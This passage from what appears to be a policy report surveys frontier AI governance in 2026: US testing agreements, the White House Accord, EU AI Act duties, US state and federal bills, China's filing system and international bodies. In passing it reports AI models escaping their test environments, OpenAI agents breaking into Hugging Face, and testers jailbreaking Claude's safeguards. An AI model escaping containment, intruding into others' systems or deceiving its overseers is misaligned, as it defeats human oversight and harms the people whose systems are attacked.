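In the Claude tests, the American testers used publicly known jailbreaks and got past the built-in safeguards in most cases, but Anthropic still launched the model. That may have been reasonable, because other models of the time had similar weaknesses. Such an agreement requires a developer to share the models it has promised to share, but allows it to release a model that did badly in the tests.

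In 2026 the Trump administration set up a broader scheme. The newsletter Superintelligence reported in May that officials were considering a review modelled on the UK institute's work. On 2 June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it.

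The details followed at a White House meeting on 4 August, but the government has not published them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers are unhappy about this. They have reason to be, since they can't prepare for rules they haven't seen or tell whether officials treat larger rivals the same way. Goryachev, a commentator, writes that models are tested up to 30 days before public release and that the large companies helped decide which models the scheme covers.

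Testing shortly before release also misses dangers that arise earlier. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments, and a model can do that months before release. The Accord's monitoring during training and the Paris promise on shutdown during internal use cover this earlier period, but neither gives a government institute access to the model.

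Governments can also act outside their testing agreements. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary review, Anthropic took its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that a government directive had barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic complied, although it did not think the government's security concern justified the step. Developers negotiating voluntary tests now know that the same government may order a model off the market.

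### Do governments orchestrate these arrangements?

The three arrangements are similar in what makes them binding, and differ more in who checks.

| | White House Accord | Paris Call | Testing agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rule? | The administration and six companies | Governments and companies that signed, with France in the lead | An institute and each developer |
| What makes it binding? | A public promise | A public promise | A voluntary agreement |
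| Who checks? | Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees | Outside evaluators and national authorities, to an extent not yet settled | The institute, for the models it receives |
| What follows a breach? | No set penalty; criticism and possibly a consumer-protection case | No set penalty; criticism | No set penalty; criticism or government pressure |
| Who is inside? | Six American companies | Six governments and ten companies; others may join | Developers that agree to tests |

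All three are cooperative arrangements, because the developers chose to agree to them. They are also "orchestration" in the broad sense, since governments brought the companies together and supported the work without commanding it.

The label "orchestration" fits less well under the narrower definition of Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl, which requires an independent intermediary. The White House dealt directly with the six companies, and the institutes dealt directly with the developers whose models they tested, so both cases count as collaboration in that scheme. The Accord's auditors don't seem to qualify as intermediaries, because the companies hire them and the government gives them no support.

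That could change if the White House backed the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the Authority then set rules for developers and auditors. The Paris Call is already a little closer to orchestration, because the signatories want the international network of testing institutes to help make evaluations comparable. But the institutes belong to governments, so the network is hardly an independent intermediary.

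The White House also seems to have no support it could withdraw from a company that neglected the Accord, apart from its public approval.

### Could consumer-protection law make a pledge enforceable?

American law forbids deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long treated some broken public promises as deception. If a company promises in its privacy policy not to sell customers' data and then sells it, the FTC can act, even if no law required the promise. It has also pursued companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary privacy schemes between the United States and Europe.

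The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the same could happen with the Accord, because the companies made their commitments in public. Cato, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, likes the combination of flexible rules and a threat of punishment. The paper concludes that the government has secured a means of enforcement, but this is overstated because much depends on what a company has told its customers.

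To prove deception, the FTC would have to show that a company was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions. For example, a developer might tell hospitals that an independent auditor checks its safeguards every three months when no auditor has visited for a year. A hospital may have relied on that false claim. If the developer says only that every company should have an auditor, it has expressed an opinion, which is much harder to prove false.

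The Accord's statement that the companies "are committed" to the four layers falls somewhere between these examples. A company might sincerely intend to keep the promise and then fail. The FTC would have a stronger case against a company that falsely claimed in January to have met the December deadlines.

Even a successful case might do little for safety. The FTC usually responds to a first deception by ordering the company to stop, and can seek fines if the company breaks the order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ended the agency's main way of recovering customers' money. Because the offence is misleading people, a developer could usually comply in future by withdrawing the promise, and its lawyers would have good reason to make the next one vaguer. The FTC would also have to be willing to embarrass an administration whose president signed the Accord.

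Private lawsuits offer another route. Cato argues that audit reports could help a court distinguish reckless or negligent conduct from a genuine accident. A developer that had ignored its auditor's warnings would have a weak defense if its model then caused harm. That risk may encourage developers to choose auditors who put few warnings in writing.

### Auditors without rules

The Accord depends heavily on outside auditors, but Mondaq points out that it neither names any nor sets technical standards for what they must test. Anthropic might be able to count METR as its auditor, since METR staff already examine its systems from the inside. Another company could hire an accounting firm to read its written procedures, and both companies could claim to have met the December deadline.

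Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them with poor work. The author has a commercial interest in such rules, but the problem is real. Suppose a thorough audit costs $5 million, a superficial one costs $500,000, and both end in a report that the safeguards work. If customers can't tell the reports apart, a developer saves $4.5 million with the superficial audit, and the careful auditor loses the contract.

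Cato defends developers' freedom to choose auditors who have no government licence, because it fears the usual problems of licensing. Mondaq warns that detailed technical rules could soon become obsolete. But a government can regulate auditors without prescribing every test. It could bar them from holding shares in the developer, guarantee them access to the systems they assess and require them to report directly to the board.

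The United States similarly changed its rules for financial audits after Enron collapsed. A 2002 law created a board to inspect the audit firms of listed companies and set standards for their work. Those companies still choose their own auditors, but the law gives the choice to a committee of independent directors instead of the managers. Under the Accord, such a committee receives the auditor's reports, but managers can still choose the auditor.

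## Where does the law bind developers, and how much does it leave to them?

A company that ignores the White House Accord faces no set penalty, but since January 2026 California has been able to fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety policy. The European Union and China also have binding rules, and two more American states will begin to apply theirs in 2027. Most of these laws require a developer to manage serious risks but let it decide how much risk is acceptable. The laws differ more in who writes the remaining details, who checks the developer's work and what a regulator can do about a dangerous model.

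### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also apply these rules to models below that threshold.

Developers of such models have four main duties. They must evaluate the model, including with tests that try to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model from theft and attack. Releasing the model under an open licence does not exempt a developer from these duties, according to the news site Arab48. The Act does not specify which tests a developer must run or how much risk is too much.

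The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to meet them for models already on the market by then. A developer may therefore have to comply for its newest model but not yet for an older one that people still use.

It is less clear how far the Act covers unreleased models. The text excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, but Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. This matters because several of the 2026 incidents began during tests.

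### How the Code of Practice turns duties into steps

The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to show developers one way to comply. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. For a new model, the main steps are roughly these:

1. The developer writes a framework that defines levels of risk and states which of them it will accept.
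2. It tests the model for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation of people.
3. It compares the results with its own limits, allows a margin for error, and goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.
4. It sends a report on the model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally by the day of launch.
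5. It monitors the model after launch and reports serious incidents.

The Code is more specific about procedure than about risk. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It must bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. But each developer sets its own limits on acceptable risk, so two signatories could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions.

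Even so, the Code's signatories, including Anthropic, have accepted something close to the promise that Anthropic removed from its own policy in February 2026. They have agreed not to proceed with a model if they consider its systemic risks unacceptable. The commitment has no exception for when a rival has weaker safeguards, although each signatory still decides what counts as acceptable.

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed too. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of meeting them. The Commission has suggested that such a company compare its measures with the Code and explain the differences, and has warned that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

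The Code is therefore less optional than it looks. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects developers to have signed it or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". His law firm represents developers before the Office, so he has seen the process from their side.

### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

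Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, lists powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

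The Commission used its investigative powers within a month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent two sets of requests for information in August. One covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and covered how they complied with copyright law. Most of those companies may have faced questions only about data and copyright, though news reports often give the figure of 30 as if every request concerned dangerous models.

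The Commission did not publish the companies' names, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. A developer that sends false or incomplete answers risks a fine. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, went further, saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Public accounts up to early December describe requests and warnings, not fines or recalls. The powers were then only four months old, and this short record doesn't show whether the Commission would remove a model that millions of Europeans use.

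The Commission can recall a model from the European market, but it can't stop a training run in California or delete copies of an open-weight model from people's computers.

The Office is trying to depend less on what developers tell it. It is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser. A panel of 60 experts also advises it. Mätzler adds that the Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other developers' models. These channels could reveal problems that a developer leaves out of its reports.

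### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table draws on the text of California's statute in *California SB 53* (2025), from the AI law archive AGORA, and on the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

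| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
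| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Californian law makes a large developer's safety policy enforceable. The developer must publish and follow a framework on ten subjects, including how it sets risk thresholds, secures its models against theft and decides whether to release them. The attorney general can sue if the developer breaks the framework or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance. A breach is enough to sue, whereas consumer-protection law would require proof that the developer had misled customers.

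However, the state does not approve the framework, so a developer with a poor one can still comply with the law. Companies also have a reason to promise little, because vague commitments are hard to break. A developer can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it, undermines the developer's controls, and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to tell California that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A company could argue that such an attack injured nobody and that any deception happened in a test.

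The law is stronger on models that a company uses internally. A large developer must send California's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from such use, normally every three months. The state keeps these summaries confidential, and from 2027 it will publish anonymised reports on incidents. The law also protects employees who assess these risks if they report a serious danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. California's law already requires this channel, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as an Illinois innovation.

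The fines are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer expects to gain $100 million by launching a model a month early without the assessments its framework requires. A single fine of $1 million would not deter it, even if the state were certain to discover the breach, though embarrassment, lawsuits or the loss of government customers might.

### What will the Illinois auditors check?

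Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit, but law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit covers the developer's internal controls and its obligations under the act. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on frameworks. On DLA Piper's narrower reading, an auditor might not have to check whether the developer reported incidents on time.

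On either reading, the auditor mainly checks whether the company follows the rules, including those it wrote itself. If a framework lets a developer release a model with a 5% chance of helping someone build a weapon, the auditor checks that the developer measured the risk and applied the limit, but does not have to decide whether 5% is too high.

Illinois also needs people who can do the audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) say in a newspaper column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, that the law describes a profession that does not yet exist. That is slightly exaggerated, since METR and a few other groups already evaluate models and safety practices, but those groups are small. The first audits are not due until 2028, which gives firms some time to hire and train staff.

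### Private verification bodies

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would give outside checkers a larger role. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it with Democrat Lori Trahan and others. It would divide developers into three tiers. The description below follows the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
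| Frontier developer | Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimums; hire an annual auditor; register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed verification body for continuing assessment |

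A licensed verification body would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, which the Illinois auditor need not do. It could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the development, release or internal use of the model. This would link the ability to check developers to the authority to stop them, which Rosenbacke and colleagues found to be separate in the present system.

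The secretary's provisional orders would expire after 45 days and final ones after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding of danger. The developer could challenge an order in a hearing and then in court. A developer that violated an order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million per day for most other breaches. The developer in the earlier example, which gained $100 million from a month's violation, could face up to $30 million at the ordinary rate and up to $300 million for defying an order.

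The test for "good enough" in the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is hard to apply. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model is expected to produce benefits worth $60 billion but might cause a disaster costing $2 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $20 billion and the model passes, but if the chance is 4%, the expected loss is $80 billion and it fails. Nobody can reliably distinguish 1% from 4% for today's models. The test could also allow a large risk to people who get none of the benefits.

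The rules on licences are better designed. The government would revoke a verification body's licence if models the body had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the body had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer ignored. A verification body would therefore protect itself by putting warnings in writing, which an auditor concerned only with pleasing its client has an incentive to avoid.

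California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let developers choose whether to have their AI models certified by private bodies approved by the attorney general. Developers that obtained a certificate would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries or damage. That protection could encourage developers to seek certification, but a certifier that carelessly approved an unsafe model would also make it harder for victims to recover their losses. FRONTIER instead makes verification compulsory for the largest companies, and the bill's summary mentions no protection from lawsuits.

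### Federal bills and their prospects

The United States still has no federal statute on frontier safety. The FRONTIER Act went to House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by November (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). None of that summer's AI bills had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

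Anthropic has offered legislators its own draft. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says the draft would also require outside evaluation and a warning to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding an imminent danger. But to halt a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend one. Anthropic has an interest in that limit, because the government forced it to withdraw its newest models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER.

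The draft may be broader than FRONTIER in one respect. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the framework behind it covers developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. Developers must meet both a revenue and a spending threshold to fall into FRONTIER's upper tiers, so a company that spent $5 billion on training before selling anything would remain in the lowest tier, without an audit, however dangerous its model was.

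Both bills would override at least some state rules. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents this as a way to avoid differing state rules, while FRONTIER's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws it would override. Replacing those laws could strengthen safety, since the federal bill has higher fines and a power to stop models. But it would also prevent states from adding safeguards if the federal regulator was reluctant to act.

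Other proposals go further. Senator Maria Cantwell wants independent audits to confirm that a covered model meets federal safeguards before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and Crowell & Moring sees support for safety rules in both parties. However, the Republican president prefers voluntary measures and could veto such rules.

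### The FTC and enforcement after the fact

In the meantime, the federal government relies on general laws. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deception. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. The FTC has used this rule against companies with weak data security, including the hotel group Wyndham, although no statute specified how hotels had to protect their computers.

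An FTC inquiry can still change a company's future conduct, because companies often settle by accepting an order. In data-security cases, such orders have required outside assessments for as long as 20 years. A developer could therefore have to undergo audits even though Congress has not passed a law requiring them. The order would bind only that company, though, and its rivals would have to guess what the agency expected of them.

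LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* compares rules that prevent harm with rules that respond to it. Responding to harm lets regulators learn from real cases and avoid banning useful products because of a bad prediction. Prevention matters more when the harm can't be undone. A penalty may be adequate after a leak of customers' data, but it would do little for people killed by a pathogen that an AI system helped make. The prospect of a penalty might still have made the developer more careful, if it expected to be in business after the disaster and have to pay.

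### Filing and approval in China

China controls the public launch of AI services more directly. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file the details with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this requirement covers most public chatbots.

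A company tests its own model, then submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials may ask for changes or run their own tests before the national office decides. The process is formally called "filing", but it works much like a licence because a company can't lawfully launch its service without completing it. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed it. An application that only uses another company's registered model can follow a simpler procedure.

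The tests are unusually specific, so companies can measure their results and officials can check them. A technical document from 2024 calls for companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. It also calls for at least 500 questions that the model should decline, with a refusal rate of at least 95%.

Most of the questions concern content, such as challenges to the political system, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could pass and still be able to break into a company's network. The measures also exclude models not offered to the public, so a developer would not need approval for an experimental agent used only by its own researchers.

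Voluntary pledges cover some of this gap. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, promised through an industry alliance to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and protect them from attack. These promises resemble those of American developers and likewise set no fixed penalty for breaking them. So a Chinese developer must satisfy the state about its chatbot's politics, but has more freedom in how it tests whether the chatbot would help with biological weapons.

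### Principles or detailed rules?

China's 95% requirement is a rule, while the EU's duty to reduce systemic risk is a principle. A developer can easily tell whether it has met a rule, and a regulator can easily prove a breach. But a rule can become outdated, and a company may train its model to pass the required test questions without making it safer. Principles last longer and cover dangers that nobody listed, but they lead to arguments over what they require.

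*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and adding rules as knowledge improves. It argues that researchers understand the risks poorly, many safety methods are new, and developers are best placed to improve those methods. It adds that regulators have limited expertise and information, and would find it easier to judge a company's approach than to design one.

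An official who can't say which test would reveal a dangerous model may also be unable to tell whether the developer's own test was any good. The World Internet Conference found that most of the 24 countries it studied were weaker at technical evaluation and checking compliance than at setting up institutions. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for controlling how AI systems are deployed. A regulator with these weaknesses would struggle to enforce a principle against a developer with hundreds of specialists.

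Schuett and colleagues accept that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so their approach depends on building up regulators quickly and letting outsiders see closely what developers do. They add that a more rule-based approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong. Without capable supervision, a principle can leave developers, in effect, to regulate themselves.

The law can set fixed rules for some duties and leave others to judgement. Rules work well for deadlines for reporting incidents, evaluators' access and auditors' share ownership, because lawmakers can specify them without predicting the technology. Deciding whether a new capability is too dangerous to release requires judgement. The European Code and the American state laws combine rules and judgement in roughly this way.

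Computing thresholds can become outdated. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's systemic-risk duties but outside the American state laws. Better methods may soon let such a model do what only larger ones can do now. The Commission can lower its threshold or designate individual models, and California must review its definitions every year. FRONTIER would let the new regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover smaller models that became dangerous.

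### The risk of capture

Capture means a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. The information gap makes this more likely because officials depend on developers to explain the technology. Officials may also want jobs with those developers later, and developers who help write a standard can make it match what they already do.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois law. The local radio station Rewind 93.5 reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, a safety group, Republican senators and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified who could carry out an audit, what it should cover and how to protect companies' secrets. Legislators also postponed the audits by a year and added a clause to prevent private lawsuits.

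Some of these changes help the companies. Others are ordinary drafting, since auditors need a clear task and nobody benefits from publishing the details of a model's security. The ban on private lawsuits is more worrying because it leaves enforcement to one elected attorney general, whom a large employer might influence. Still, Illinois became the first state to compel audits, which would be hard to explain if the companies had controlled the result.

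CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed FRONTIER's outside reviews too. Its support is consistent with both a sincere wish for common rules and the charge that the law protects incumbents, so the law's details are better evidence than who supports it.

A private checker is open to capture as well, because the developer chooses and pays it. FRONTIER would require verification bodies to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, would report on that independence every year. Even so, there may be only five or six very large developers, and a body that gets a third of its income from one of them has a strong reason to please it.

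### Between command and co-regulation

All these regimes are hierarchical, because the state can punish a company that never agreed to the rules, but they differ in how much of the work they leave to private actors.

| | EU AI Act and Code | American state laws | FRONTIER Act, if passed | China's filing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rule? | EU legislators set duties; experts wrote the Code; developers set risk limits | Legislatures set subjects and deadlines; developers write the frameworks | Congress and a federal regulator set minimums; developers write the frameworks | The state, including detailed tests |
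| What makes it binding? | Law; the Code is one way to comply | Law, including the duty to follow one's own framework | Federal law | Regulation; no public launch without filing |
| Who checks? | The AI Office and outside evaluators | State officials, mostly from reports; auditors in Illinois | Auditors, licensed bodies and the regulator | The company first, then provincial and national officials |
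| What follows a breach? | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall | Fines up to $1 million or $3 million | Daily fines; suspension if danger is imminent | Refusal, warnings or suspension of the service |
| Who is inside? | Developers that put large models on the EU market | Developers above the thresholds that do business in the state | Developers above the thresholds in American commerce | Services offered to the public in mainland China |

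China's system is closest to command, at least for content. The EU's is co-regulation with strong public powers, since private parties fill in most of the detail but the Commission can reject what they propose. California's law resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no regulator approves a company's rules in advance. FRONTIER would move closer to enforced self-regulation through its federal minimums and licensed verifiers.

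The laws' treatment of unreleased models does not follow these labels. California has some of the smallest fines, but it requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use. China's approval system applies only once a company offers a service to the public. FRONTIER would let the government suspend internal use in an emergency, but only after someone had recognised the danger and told the secretary of commerce.

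## How do states coordinate with one another, and where do they compete?

No government can legislate for another, so a government that wants to influence AI safety abroad has to persuade other governments, share information with them or put pressure on them, for example by restricting chip exports. So far, governments have agreed most readily on how to test models and competed hardest to build the most capable ones.

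### The network of testing institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) connects the government institutes that test AI models. UK AISI, the British institute, lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list has nine countries and the EU, while Belfield counted ten countries. China and India are not members.

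Governments founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They changed the name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became coordinator. The UK government, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The US government had already removed "safety" from the name of its institute, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that it later did the same with a related industry consortium. The new name may therefore have helped keep the Trump administration in the network.

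In a joint test, several institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare the results. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in 2024 on Meta's Llama 3.1, using test software that the latter two had developed. The pilot showed that small differences in method could change the scores. For example, if a model answers a hard question correctly 30% of the time, an institute that allows one attempt will record a success rate of about 30%, while one that allows five independent attempts and requires only one correct answer will record about 83%.

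In February 2026 the network's members agreed on principles for the objectives, transparency and reproducibility of AI tests, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). They did not settle what information institutes should share or how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone. In July the network published a best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

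No member of the network has to act on the results of a joint test. If the Japanese institute found that an American model could help someone make a pathogen, the US government could still let the developer release it. Governments don't have to accept one another's results either, and Partnership on AI, a non-profit, still lists mutual recognition of evaluations as something for them to establish. These limits matter less for the network's main work, which is agreeing on common test methods. A bigger weakness is that China is not a member, even though people in many countries download Chinese models.

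### Summits, the UN and the Council of Europe

| Body | Who takes part | Legal force | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | None | Declarations and company pledges |
| UN scientific panel | 40 researchers | None; it advises | First assessment, July 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society | None | First meeting, July 2026 |
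| Council of Europe convention | States in and outside Europe, and the EU | Binding on parties once in force | A treaty, open for signature since 2024 |

The summits have had more effect through the work they started than through their declarations. The Bletchley summit led to the testing institutes and to an international scientific report on AI safety. Bucknall and colleagues note that 30 countries, including the United States and China, took part in the report's interim edition.

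The UN panel has a wider mandate. Finlay explains in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026) that all 193 member states established it, and that the Global Dialogue is supposed to turn its evidence into direction for policymakers. She co-led the Dialogue's session on safety, so she has a stake in its success. She compares the effort with the founding of the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944, but that organisation rests on a treaty, while the panel can only inform governments. Chatham House, a British think tank, warns that the UN's search for consensus tends to produce agreements weak enough for everyone to accept.

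The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty in the table. It requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it in 2024, but it binds only those that ratify it. The convention excludes national defence, lets parties exempt national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use, so it would do little about an AI agent that escaped during training.

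China has proposed its own body, a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025 and suggested basing in Shanghai. The proposal emphasises access to AI more than Western proposals usually do. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping has offered to help developing countries build AI capabilities and has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries. Governments that want affordable models have good reason to be interested in the organisation, even if it does nothing about dangerous models.

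The UK chairs the G20 in 2027, which gives it a chance to take the network's testing methods to China, India and Brazil. But the G20 works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement, and its declarations are not binding.

In an open letter of 13 October, about 400 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed an international organisation with a narrower task (Report.az, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). It would set standards for containing AI models that are good at hacking and keep a register of serious incidents. Developers would at first have to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks. This would address the kind of escape that happened in 2026, but it would also make agents harder to test, since much of their work takes place online.

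### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington, and both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of their dialogue on AI. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and expected the exchange "in November 2026". Only the American wording allowed for an exchange before November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that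 the White House also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term for AI, but the Chinese announcement did not use it.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. In a speech reported on 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", but gives no details of them. Reports of the summit describe a conversation between the presidents but no separate session of the dialogue. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that officials were still due to settle the channel's details in the following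 days.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's claim that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden had agreed only on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But the Chinese state news agency's account, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), describes Xi speaking more generally of keeping AI "under human control". Requiring humans to be "involved" is also a weak standard, because an officer who approves 200 targets an hour would meet it while spending only 18 seconds on each.

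An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into an American power company during a test, a quick warning from Beijing might stop Washington from treating the break-in as an attack by the Chinese state. This works only if the developer notices the problem and tells its government, and the government is willing to admit it. The warning may also come late, since OpenAI took about two months to understand what its agents had been doing.

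Berkowitz points out that neither side has explained which incidents call for a warning or what a warning should contain. The two militaries have gone further in avoiding accidents at sea and in the air. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes their annual review of whether both sides have followed agreed rules for encounters. Even an established channel can fail if nobody answers, as in February 2023, when China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

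### What can rivals share safely?

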